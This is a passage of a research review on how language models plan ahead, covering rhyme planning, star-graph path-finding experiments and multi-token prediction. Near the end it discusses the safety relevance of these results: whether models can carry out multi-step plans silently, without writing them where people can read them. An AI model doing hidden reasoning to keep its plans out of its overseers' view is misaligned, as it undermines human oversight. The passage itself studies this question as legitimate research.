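The Haiku examples are also a favourable selection. Lindsey and colleagues call the cases in their paper success stories and say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Still, the 25 poems were a random sample, and the edit worked in 70% of them, so the effect can't be peculiar to one couplet. In Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' edits at the line break changed the rhyme about half the time, which is further evidence that Claude models store something about the rhyme there.

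Only Anthropic can repeat the experiment on Haiku, but other researchers can replace hidden states in any open model their hardware can run, and they don't need a transcoder to do it. Jacopin proposes using this method to find the smallest model in which the whole Haiku result holds.

### Why planning appears late

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears only in larger models because it is hard to learn. A model has to represent the planned word and also learn how that word should affect the words before it, which differs from task to task. Learning to use "an" before a vowel, for example, does not help a model lead up to a rhyme. They expect a model to learn such skills only after it has exhausted simpler ways of improving its predictions.

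Planning would then develop piecemeal, starting with the common, simple tasks that matter most for the training loss. Articles are very common in English and require planning only one word. Couplets are rare, and a model can rhyme fairly well just by attending to earlier text. This fits the results for Qwen-3-14B, which plans for "an" but seldom for a whole line of verse.

Teacher forcing may add to the delay. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its early choices, such as a wrong article.

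Comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions are only weak evidence on this point, because instruction tuning can involve several kinds of training. The tuned versions generally scored higher on Maar and colleagues' measures of planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that the tuned Qwen-3 models were much better at choosing "is" but slightly worse at choosing "an". They suggest that this reflects the data in each training stage, since instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics and choosing between "a" and "an" is closer to ordinary text.

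## Path-finding on star graphs and the limit on steps learned without guidance

A model that plans for a rhyme, or chooses "an" before "accountant", only has to anticipate one word. Solving a problem before writing any of it can take a chain of steps, each depending on the one before. Researchers study this with a path-finding puzzle in which they control the length of the chain and a model that doesn't look ahead can only guess.

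### A star graph worked by hand

A star graph has a central point, the source, with several branches of equal length running out from it. One branch ends at the target, and the task is to find the path from source to target. Suppose the source is 7, the target is 8, and the branches are 7-4-9-2 and 7-1-5-8. The model doesn't see the branches laid out like this. It gets the links in random order, followed by the source and the target:

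5-8, 7-4, 9-2, 1-5, 4-9, 7-1; from 7 to 8

The first move from 7 is to either 4 or 1. The links near 7 don't show which is right, because both points have one link back to 7 and one link onward, and the numbers are arbitrary labels. The choice becomes clear when the path is traced backward from the target, 8. Its only link goes to 5, the other link at 5 goes to 1, and the other link at 1 goes to 7, so the right first move is 1. The rest of the path is easy, since 1 leads only to 5 and 5 leads only to 8.

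Tracing back from 8 to 7 takes three steps, so this graph has a look-ahead depth of three. A model could also search forwards and check which branch reaches 8, but it would have to track several branches in parallel. It can do part of the work while it reads the list, such as joining links that share a point. But it can't start tracing from 8 until it has read the target, and it has to finish before it writes its first move.

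With two branches, a random choice is right half the time. With ten, it is right a tenth of the time.

### Why ordinary training fails on the puzzle

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the puzzle in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to sharpen a common criticism of language models, that small errors add up. If a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake. But such a model may have a good plan and make mistakes only in carrying it out, and a program that checks its output could catch them. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued that the failure can happen earlier, during training, so that the model never learns to plan.

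The cause is teacher forcing. When the model predicts the 5 in "7, 1, 5, 8", it already has the 1 as input, so it only needs to find the link that leads on from 1 and copy the number at the other end. It can find the 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. The model learns the shortcut quickly. After that, these tokens contribute almost nothing to training, and only the first move still depends on finding the path.

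That single token is a very weak signal, because it rewards the model only if every step of the trace is right. If the model goes wrong at the first step back from 8, it ends up at an arbitrary point, and its answer is no better than a guess even if it does all the other steps correctly. If there are ten operations it might learn for each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and a nearly correct one earns no more reward than a hopeless one. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed to learn from the first move alone grows exponentially with the number of steps. They also list exceptions, such as a model that already tends to repeat the same operation at each step and so has only one operation to find.

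Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs: a small GPT with no pretraining, the pretrained GPT-2 large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Even after fitting the training data perfectly, all three scored about as well as random guessing on new graphs of the same shape. When given a randomly chosen first move, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target, as one would expect if they had learned only the shortcut.

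The results for GPT-2 large, with the two fixes that Bachmann and Nagarajan tried, were as follows:

| Branches | Steps from source to target | Ordinary training | Whole path, nothing revealed | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 49% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% | 99% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 19 | 49% | 0% | 99.9% |

The first fix removes the shortcut by giving the model copies of a meaningless dummy token in place of the correct path, so it has to predict 1, 5 and 8 from the list of links alone. GPT-2 large learned most of the graphs this way, including one with two branches and nine steps, where it got 98.8% of the paths right. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that such a model must compute and store the entire path before it outputs the first move. So a model can work out a complete multi-step solution in advance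 for this narrow kind of problem. GPT-2 large also learned the later points of the path before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked backwards from the target.

However, this training is difficult. The small GPT learned only the easiest graph, Mamba learned none, and even GPT-2 large failed when the graph had 20 branches or the path had 19 steps.

The second fix was to have the model write the path backwards, as 8, 5, 1, 7. Each point is then a single look-up from the one before, and all three models learned nearly all the graphs. So the models could learn single look-ups, but in ordinary training they failed to learn to chain several together before writing anything.

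### What makes the task so hard to learn

Bachmann and Nagarajan took the failure as a warning about next-token prediction in general. Frydenlund disputes this in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025). Frydenlund had already examined the shortcut explanation in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) and shown that a decoder can in principle represent a solution, but it remained open whether ordinary training could find one.

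Frydenlund first confirmed the failure. An eight-layer decoder didn't learn graphs of just nine points, with two branches and four steps, even though it saw up to 100 million examples and never had to reuse a fixed training set. But several small changes to the training made such graphs learnable:

- hiding some of the earlier path tokens from the model;
- sometimes using a point in the middle of a branch as the target;
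- mixing graphs with branches of different lengths;
- training on certain branching trees and testing on star graphs.

Frydenlund argues that each change helps by giving the model an easier version of the same problem. Suppose the model has to predict the 5 in "7, 1, 5, 8" while the 1 is hidden. It can't look up what follows 1, but it can trace one step back from 8, which is also the first step towards finding the 1. Likewise, if 5 is the target, the path from 7 is one step shorter. Once the model has learned the short trace, it can extend it. The models learn the task even under the changes that leave the shortcut available, so Frydenlund concludes that the main problem is the original task's lack of easier parts to learn first, rather than the shortcut.

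Another experiment suggests that choosing a branch isn't the difficult part either. Frydenlund had models write down the first and last point of every branch, in pairs, before writing the path. The models learned which points begin branches and which end them, but not which belong together. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Matching the two ends of a branch requires following links, not choosing between alternatives, so Frydenlund questions whether the puzzle is about planning. That is a fair objection to calling it a planning test, but it matters less for whether a pass can work through several dependent steps, because matching the ends requires doing so.

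The order of the list also matters, because each token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the link 1-5 comes before 5-8, the model can combine them at 5-8, but if the order is reversed, it has to combine them elsewhere. When Frydenlund kept each branch's links in order but still mixed the branches together, the model could learn the small graphs without other help.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) also points out that Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their models to predict only the path, whereas ordinary pretraining makes a model predict every token, including those that describe the problem. When ordinary transformers were also trained to predict the list of links, they learned the task with perfect accuracy, although they needed a great deal of data.

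The original failure is easy to reproduce, though. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), models that write from left to right again scored about 20%, no better than chance. Diffusion models, which can fill in an answer's tokens in any order, learned the task by working backward from the target. But their training was unstable, and runs that didn't find the backward order early could also end up guessing.

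Frydenlund calls the conjecture that the failure extends to more complex planning "unfounded, or at least extremely limited". The evidence supports this criticism of the claim about next-token prediction in general, because ordinary training succeeds after minor changes. But none of Frydenlund's changes kept working as the branches became longer or more numerous.

### Training on many depths at once

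Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got models to look much further ahead by training them on problems of many different depths. They used more general graphs of one-way links, in which a point can have several links in and out. The model received a list of links, a start and a goal, and had to output only the next point on a path to the goal.

A transformer with only six layers chose the right next point almost every time, at every look-ahead depth from 1 to 20, when trained on 883 million examples generated fresh throughout training, with each depth equally common. The balance was essential, because a second model trained on random networks, where the goal is usually one or two steps away, had low accuracy even at five steps, though its training data included some examples that deep.

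To find out how the successful model did it, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights and input tokens to trace which ones affected the answer. For each point, the model builds a record of the other points reachable from it, and each layer merges these records. For example, if 1 links to 3 and 3 links to 5, merging the records for 1 and 3 adds 5 to the record for 1. As with the shuffled cups, the distance covered can double with each layer, so six layers are more than enough for 20 steps.

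This method accounted for almost all of the examples that Saparov and colleagues examined in the trained models, but they didn't find it in an untrained network. The trained models didn't always merge the largest records available, presumably because they had more layers than they needed. This helps explain why a model trained on depths up to 12 also worked at depths 13 and 14, but no deeper.

With eight layers, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the number of points in the graph grew, and larger models didn't learn it from fewer examples. Letting the model write out its search didn't solve this problem either. In that experiment, the model had to keep track of the points it had visited and turn back at dead ends, which is harder than following a single branch back from its end.

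In Saparov and colleagues' main model, every position could attend to the whole list, so it was also not a decoder. In a separate test, decoders had the same difficulty with larger graphs.

Frydenlund's eight-layer decoder failed at four steps, but the number of layers is clearly not the obstacle at such short distances. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that a suitably constructed transformer with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 33 steps with eight layers.

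### One depth, and only the final answer

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) investigated why Bachmann and Nagarajan found complete failure where Saparov and colleagues found nearly perfect search. They suspected that the mixture of depths was responsible. Going from five steps to six requires only one more repetition of the same operation, so a model that has learned the easy cases can extend its method to harder ones. They wanted to know how many steps a model can learn without these easier cases.

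Xu and colleagues returned to star graphs and trained each model on a single depth and number of branches. The model had to output only the first move, so it received no training signal for intermediate steps. This also ruled out the Clever Hans shortcut, because the model was never shown part of the path to copy from. They started at a depth of three, because at a depth of two the answer is the target's only neighbour. They randomised the labels and the order of the links, and removed any training graph that also appeared in the test set.

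They compared graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. Accuracy alone would be misleading, since 70% is a modest result with two branches and a good one with ten, so they used a skill score. With k branches, it is

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Random guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect performance gives a skill of 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

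A model counted as able to plan at a given depth if, for at least one of the five numbers of branches, its skill was above zero by a margin that random guessing would reach at most once in 100,000 tests. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, for example, the model needed at least 26% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The criterion is generous, because a model could pass with a small advantage on one type of graph.

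| Model | Training examples per type of graph | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None, but three worked examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer was trained from scratch, while Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen models and GPT-4o, meaning they trained these existing models further. They couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they turned off its written reasoning and put three solved graphs in the prompt, each showing only the correct first move. Without these examples, GPT-5.4 reached a depth of five.

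The small transformer's success at three steps doesn't contradict the earlier failures, because neither Bachmann and Nagarajan nor Frydenlund tested branches shorter than four steps. In all three studies, small transformers trained from scratch in the standard way failed at four steps. Xu and colleagues also tried 16 and 32 layers, wider vectors and more attention heads, but none of these helped.

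Larger models could handle more branches. The small transformer couldn't solve graphs with ten branches even at three steps, whereas Qwen2.5-7B solved them perfectly but couldn't manage four steps. The greatest depth rose by only two steps from the small transformer to GPT-4o, despite the vast increase in scale. The size of the graph doesn't explain the failures, because GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches and six steps, which have just 13 points, but solved graphs with ten branches and three steps, which have 31.

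### Two stages of learning

The training curves show that a model first learns to name one of the source's neighbours (4 or 1 in the worked example), which raises its accuracy to the level of random guessing between branches. It then either learns to trace the path or gets stuck. When the small transformer succeeded, its accuracy jumped quickly from guessing to nearly perfect. When it failed, it began to memorise the training graphs, and its loss on new graphs rose.

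With ten branches, the small transformer didn't get through the first stage, which Xu and colleagues attribute to limited capacity. The large models always got through it, and all their failures came in the second stage, where they had learned the links around the source but hadn't found a way to trace the path.

Xu and colleagues also measured the small transformer's attention at the last position. On three-step graphs with three to five branches, it concentrated on the links of the correct branch. In the clearest examples, early layers attended to the target and later layers to links progressively closer to the source. In failed runs, attention was spread evenly over the branches. These patterns fit a model tracing the path backward from the target, but Xu and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing the attention, so their evidence is weaker than Saparov and colleagues' evidence for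 merged records.

The limit of five steps is less certain than the limit of three. Qwen3-32B learned the five-step graphs with four or five branches but not those with two, three or ten. GPT-4o learned them with two, three, five and ten branches but not with four. If depth were the only obstacle, the pattern should be more regular. Chance probably affects whether a model learns the method in a given training run, and if so, more runs might have raised the limit.

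The larger models also had very little data. GPT-4o learned from 100 examples for each type of graph, and Qwen3-32B from 2,000, each seen once. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might help, but they think it unlikely to be enough, because the models went straight from perfect performance at one depth to guessing at the next. That argument isn't very strong, because if a model learns the method suddenly, a run that stops just before then will look like a complete failure. The case that more data wouldn't be enough is much stronger for small transformers, since Frydenlund's decoder failed at four steps with up to 100 million examples.

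### Finding a method and carrying it out

The most informative result comes from testing the models at depths they hadn't trained on. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B did no better than guessing on six-step graphs when Xu and colleagues trained them directly on six steps. But after training on five steps, they were above chance at six, seven and eight, although their accuracy fell as the depth increased. (One passage of the paper puts GPT-4o's limit at nine.)

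This is the basis for Xu and colleagues' distinction between discovering a strategy and executing it. Discovery depends on whether training finds parameters that contain a working method, and execution depends on what a pass can compute once the model has them. A GPT-4o that has learned the five-step puzzle can solve many six-step ones, so it can compute six steps in one decoder pass. Training on six-step graphs doesn't produce that ability because the signal from the final answer is too sparse for the model to find a working method.

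Saparov and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Their six-layer network could look 20 steps ahead because its training included easy cases it could build on. A limit on what models discover when trained on problems of a single depth is therefore not a limit on what a pass can do.

Execution can also fail on graphs deeper than those in a model's training, where many of its errors are points on the correct branch but beyond the right first move. Suppose a model has learned to solve three-step graphs like the one above by stepping back twice from the target, from 8 to 5 and then to 1. If the branch continues from 8 to a new target, 3, the same two steps lead from 3 to 8 and then to 5, one step short of the right first move. Points too far along the correct branch made up 95% of the errors for Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned only three-step graphs. On some deeper graphs, these errors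 made models score well below random guessing.

GPT-5.4's figure of seven steps is hard to place on either side of this distinction. Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on what the model could discover, because fine-tuned versions of the other models did at least as well as prompted ones. But GPT-5.4 didn't learn the puzzle from final answers at a single depth. Its earlier training may have included path-finding problems of many depths, or solutions with the steps written out, and Bachmann and Nagarajan list such training among the exceptions to their argument. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can carry out seven steps in one pass, but little evidence of how it learned to do so.

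### Writing the steps out, then taking them away

To check how hard the puzzle is when a model can write its reasoning, Xu and colleagues trained the models to output the trace from the target back to the first move ("8, 5, 1" in the worked example). The four Qwen models learned this in about 20 training updates and solved graphs with 20 steps almost perfectly. The small transformer also did well on most graphs but failed on some with many branches.

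As with the cups, writing out the steps means each pass has only one easy step to do. Here the training also gives the correct answer for every step, so the experiment changes both the work per pass and the guidance the model gets in training.

To separate the two, Xu and colleagues tried to get the small transformer to do the written reasoning within the pass, using a method called implicit chain of thought. They first trained the model to write the full trace. They then removed the first token from the answers and trained the model further, so that it had to produce "5, 1" directly. Next they removed the 5, leaving only "1". At each stage, the model had to do one more step internally, building on the method it had already learned.

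This worked only on graphs with two branches, where the small transformer reached six steps with perfect accuracy, twice the depth it had reached by learning from final answers alone. At seven steps, it got every answer wrong, which is worse than guessing between the source's neighbours. With three, four or five branches, it still managed only three steps, and with ten it failed even at three. Graphs with two branches may be easier because a model can follow one branch and, if it doesn't reach the target, choose the other.

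Xu and colleagues conclude that guidance removes the difficulty of discovery, leaving the small model's capacity as the limit. The result with two branches supports the first claim. The second is less certain, because Saparov and colleagues' network was also tiny and handled much deeper problems, though it had full attention in both directions and vastly more data. The limit may come from the compression method, which removes one written step at a time and so favors tracing one link after another. Merging records covers far more distance in the same number of layers.

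Xu and colleagues report this experiment only for the 1.6-million-parameter transformer. It is still unknown whether a model like Qwen3-32B could compress 20 written steps into one pass. The question is important because large models learned the written version so easily.

### How far the puzzle applies to language

Unlike most text, star graphs are designed so that superficial clues can't reveal the correct answer, because all the branches look the same from the source. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) shows how readily models use such clues when they exist. Its experiments use less symmetric graphs, with one or two links moved to point to either the correct or the incorrect answer. Although the moved links weren't on the path that justified the answer, they strongly affected the accuracy of models that answered directly, but hardly affected a model that wrote out its reasoning.

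In ordinary language, a clue may let a model answer a question that seems to need seven steps without taking most of them, so the limit on star graphs doesn't imply the same limit on the questions a model can answer. For the same reason, a correct answer to an ordinary question is poor evidence that the model went through the steps.

The labels in a star graph also have no meaning. There is no inherent reason for the number 5 to come between 1 and 8 on a path, whereas a language model already associates "Dallas" closely with "Texas" before it reads a prompt. Frydenlund expects meaningful labels to make the links much easier to reconstruct, and warns against using graph search as a substitute for search in natural data. Saparov and colleagues repeated their experiment with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", and training went much as before. This shows that the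 format of the links isn't crucial, but the words were invented and the networks were trained from scratch, so the sentences had no more meaning to the networks than numbers.

The puzzle's structure also occurs elsewhere. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) studies Blocksworld, a classic planning task of rearranging towers of blocks, and a formally equivalent generalised star graph. Xu and colleagues chose not to use Blocksworld because simple rules of thumb can solve part of it, which makes it closer to ordinary tasks but a worse measure of depth.

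Ordinary language model training probably lies somewhere between the two experiments. Xu and colleagues describe the mixture of depths as artificial guidance, but ordinary text also mixes easy and hard problems, which makes it more like Saparov and colleagues' data than like a set of graphs with exactly six steps. Pretraining also includes training on the tokens that describe a problem, which made the original puzzle learnable. But nobody balances the depths in ordinary text, and Saparov and colleagues' networks did badly when deep examples were rare.

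Bachmann and Nagarajan's example from language is a story with a twist. Bob turns against his friend Alex, and later turns out to have been a double agent who failed on purpose. The writer has to know that Bob is a double agent before writing the betrayal. A model trained with teacher forcing receives the betrayal and the revelation as input, so it can easily predict the resolution from them. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the model would learn to write arbitrary twists and then force an explanation onto them.

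They didn't test this. A wrong first move on a star graph makes the target unreachable, but in a story many explanations can fit the same betrayal, so a model can choose a good one afterwards. Claude's planned "rabbit" doesn't settle the question either. It shows that a model can choose a later word in advance, but getting from a carrot to a rabbit takes an association and a rhyme, not a long series of dependent steps.

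In the nearest comparison from language, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024). The models recalled each fact perfectly, but they combined separately learned facts no better than chance unless they wrote out their reasoning. Xu and colleagues cite this as a sign that the limit isn't specific to planning. However, these models failed at just two steps, while GPT-4o managed five on the star graphs, so the number of steps a model can manage depends heavily on the kind of step. The difference probably arises because a star graph supplies every link in the prompt, whereas the fine-tuned models had to recall the invented facts from their parameters.

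Xu and colleagues are mainly interested in safety. If models can't carry out long plans silently, they have to write them down, where people can read them. The results support this for models that have to discover the method from final answers alone. They are less reassuring about models that developers train on easier versions of a task, or train to work without written steps, because both approaches increased planning depth in at least some experiments.

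GPT-5.4 is the newest model in the study, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a later one. Models released since then solve much harder mathematics problems without written reasoning, so seven steps may well be too low a figure for them. We can't use mathematics problems to measure how much too low it is, because a model may reach the answer in fewer steps than a person would.

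## Training a model to predict several tokens at once

Most of the language models discussed so far learned by next-token prediction, so any planning they do is a by-product. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens from every position, which makes looking ahead part of the task. Many developers now use it, and *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way. It also speeds up text generation, which would be reason enough to adopt it even if it didn't improve planning.

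### Several predictions from one hidden state

Most later work builds on the version that Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) described in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*. The model runs a text through its layers as usual and gets one hidden state at each position. Then n output heads, each with a layer of its own, turn that hidden state into n sets of probabilities. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. Training adds up the penalties:

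Lₙ = −Σₜ Σᵢ log Pᵢ(xₜ₊ᵢ | x₁, …, xₜ), for i from 1 to n

With n = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. With n = 3, the heads at the last word of "Madison Square Garden is located in" have to predict "New", "York" and "City". If they give these tokens probabilities of 90%, 60% and 50%, the penalty at that position is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.3.

Teacher forcing still supplies the correct text up to "in", but the head for "York" doesn't receive "New" as input. It must predict "York" from the same hidden state that the first head uses. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", ordinary training rewards a representation of "accountant" at "is" only if it helps to predict "an" or is useful at a later position. With n = 2, the second head's loss rewards that representation directly, and the model can then also use it to choose the article.

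Training a model to predict several tokens at once encourages planning less than it seems to. Each head has its own layer and may work out part of its prediction there instead of relying on the shared layers. The loss also scores each later token separately, so it doesn't require the model to settle on one continuation.

### Gains on code, losses in small models

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of computer code. For every extra head, they removed a layer from the rest of the model, so that it had as many parameters as an ordinary model. They tested the models on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, and used only the first head to write the programs. At 13 billion parameters, the model trained to predict several tokens solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP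 than the ordinary model. The smallest multi-token models did worse than ordinary models of the same size.

They trained models with seven billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of code to find the best n. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt, including on APPS, a harder set.

| Tokens predicted (n) | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
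| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

Four tokens worked best on the easier problems and six or eight on the harder ones, though the differences on APPS are tiny.

The results on ordinary language were mixed. Models trained with n = 2 did as well as next-token models on multiple-choice tests, and models with n = 4 did slightly worse. Both wrote better summaries than next-token models. On school mathematics problems, the n = 2 models did better than next-token models after 200 billion tokens of training but worse after 500 billion, and the n = 4 models did worse throughout.

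Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that the method helps by giving more weight to choice points, the tokens that determine much of what follows. Suppose a program can continue in two quite different ways, and everything after the choice is easy to predict once the choice is known. A model with four heads predicts the choice itself from four earlier positions. It also predicts the next three tokens from three, two and one of those positions, respectively. All ten predictions depend on anticipating the choice, whereas a routine token accounts for only four. In general, with n heads, a choice point has a weight of n(n+1)/2 and a routine token has a weight of n, while next-token prediction gives both a weight of one. This would explain better programs whether or not the model works out the rest of the program before it chooses.

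### One extra token in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek used a sequential version for its V3 model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a small module that takes the main model's last hidden state at one position and the embedding of the next token, runs both through a single block, and predicts the token after that. In the phrase "in New York", for example, it predicts "York" from the hidden state at "in" and the embedding of "New". The report gives two reasons for the extra loss: it makes the training signal denser, and it may let the model "pre-plan its representations".

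DeepSeek compared models trained with and without the module, and removed it before testing. In the larger pair, each with 229 billion parameters, the share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 44.5% without the module to 53.7% with it. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain was about 15 problems, and on MBPP it was just 0.6 points. General text prediction hardly changed, at 0.658 bits per byte without the module and 0.657 with it.

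Developers can also keep the module to generate text faster through speculative decoding. The module drafts a token, and the main model processes the draft in its next pass and keeps it if it would have chosen the same one. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 85% to 90% of these drafts, which made generation 1.8 times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports an acceptance rate of 80% to 90% in practice.

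So once the next token is fixed, a single block can usually predict what the whole model would write after it. But the module also received "New", so its success doesn't show that the hidden state at "in" already contained "York". Much of any text also consists of easy continuations like this one. Gloeckle and colleagues' separate heads are a better test because they don't receive the tokens in between. On code, their best four-token model accepted an average of 2.5 of the three extra tokens its heads proposed. Code is unusually predictable, but this still shows that one hidden state can often supply the next four tokens.

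### Drawing several tokens from an existing model

If ordinary training already prepares a model for later tokens, it should take little extra training to make the model predict them. Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) tried this at Apple in *Your LLM Knows the Future*. They gave an ordinary model the question "what is two plus two?" followed by meaningless placeholder tokens. The words of the answer, "two plus two equals four", were all among the model's 200 most probable tokens at the placeholders. This is weak evidence, since most of those words are in the question.

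Their main experiment is more convincing. They froze all eight billion parameters of Tulu3-8B, an open model, and added eight special mask tokens to the end of the text. They then trained a small set of extra weights, active only at the masks, to predict the coming tokens there. Another small network chose each token based on the one before it. The original model checked the results, so the quality of the text didn't change.

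With one mask, the model produced 1.67 tokens per pass on average, so the extra token was right about two thirds of the time. With eight masks, it could produce up to nine tokens per pass but averaged 3.17. It averaged 5.35 on programming problems and 5.22 on school mathematics, but only 2.38 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 1.91 on questions about obscure facts. On MMLU, the eighth mask added just 0.02 tokens per pass.

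The extra weights could be very small and still give a reasonable speed-up. Samragh and colleagues take this as support for their view that the model already contained substantial knowledge of later tokens. However, the frozen model runs through all its layers at each mask's position and attends to the whole prompt from there, so it may compute later tokens at the masks instead of reading them from a plan it had already made. In either case, like the models that reconstructed whole texts from learned vectors, it produces several words in one pass without first writing the earlier ones.

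### Why separate heads write "New Angeles"

Suppose a sentence can continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with 50% probability. A perfectly trained first head gives "New" and "Los" 50% each, and a perfectly trained second head gives "York" and "Angeles" 50% each. If the program samples from the two heads separately, each of the four combinations comes up a quarter of the time. Half the output is then "New Angeles" or "Los York", which is wrong even though each head's probabilities are correct.

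It gets worse quickly with length. If there are two equally likely phrases of M tokens that differ at every position, the M separate choices all come from the same phrase with probability

2 × (1/2)^M = 1/2^(M−1)

If two sentences with no tokens in common are equally likely and a model samples each token independently, the chance that all the tokens come from the same sentence is one in two for two tokens, one in eight for four and one in 512 for ten. The chance falls further with more alternatives. With ten such sentences of ten tokens each, it is one in a billion.

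*DA-DLM* (2026) gives the general result, which also applies to models that fill in several blanks at once. For tokens y₁ to y_M and context X, separate predictions must lose at least

C = Σᵢ H(yᵢ | X) − H(y₁, …, y_M | X)

where H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a choice. In the two-city example, each token by itself carries one bit, but the pair carries only one bit in total, so the loss is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. For the phrases of M tokens it is M − 1 bits. A larger model can't reduce this. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that the fault lies in the separate outputs, with a model that can write "San York" when it fills in both words together but gets "New York" right when it writes them in order.

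There are several repairs, each with a cost:

- Sequential heads, like DeepSeek's module, receive the token just chosen, so "York" follows "New". But each extra token then needs a further step of computation, and the phrase no longer comes from a single hidden state.
- The main model can check the drafts and discard "New Angeles". The text is then as good as ordinary text, but the work on rejected tokens is wasted.
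- The program can make the random choice first and supply it as an input.

The third fix is the most relevant to planning. A program normally picks each token by drawing a random number after the model has computed the probabilities. *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models* (2025) makes these random numbers part of the model's input. If a number below one half makes the first word "New", the position that predicts the second word also receives that number and can output "York". The model can then produce tokens that fit together in a single pass, limited only by its capacity. However, it has to do all the work in that pass, including any steps that depend on one another.

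For a model trained with separate heads, the hidden state that minimizes the loss represents both New York and Los Angeles. The program chooses between them by sampling after the pass has ended, so we shouldn't expect the hidden state to specify one city before "New" is written.

### Tasks that need a leap of thought

Some texts are hard to write unless the writer makes a hidden choice first. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first and then find two things it connects.

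They built four simplified tasks of this kind. In one, each of many "parents" has a set of "children", and the model has to write two children followed by the parent they share. The sensible method is to choose a parent first. But under teacher forcing, the model always receives the two correct children before it predicts the parent, so it only needs to look up what they have in common. As on the star graphs, training then no longer rewards choosing the parent in advance, and the model has to learn which children go together pair by pair. With 100 parents of 20 children each, that means learning about 40,000 pairs of siblings instead of 2,000 links between parents and children, which takes far more data.

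Nagarajan and colleagues measured how many of a model's outputs were valid, absent from the training data and not repeats of one another. They trained the multi-token models with a mix of ordinary training and the dummy-token method that Bachmann and Nagarajan had used on star graphs. In Gemma 2B, this raised the score nearly fivefold on the two tasks that required connecting memorised facts. The ordinary models' failures were mostly repeats of their training data. In a transformer with 86 million parameters, the gains were much smaller or absent.

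The researchers also put a meaningless random string, or seed, in front of each training example and gave the trained model new seeds. The outputs then varied even when the model always took the most probable token. One explanation they offer is that the seed lets the model fix a single idea at the start, instead of keeping many ideas open while it writes. That would resemble supplying the random choice in advance, but they say they don't know why arbitrary seeds work or whether seeds would help on realistic text.

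These results are more direct evidence of planning than scores on programming problems, because the best method requires the model to choose the last token first. They also suggest that ordinary training can work on these tasks, but inefficiently, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data.

### How far ahead it still helps

The best number of tokens depends heavily on the task. Gloeckle and colleagues also trained models that read and write single bytes, each about a third of a token in their data. Predicting eight bytes raised the MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%. Predicting 32 bytes, or about 12 tokens, still raised it to 23.0%, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on HumanEval.

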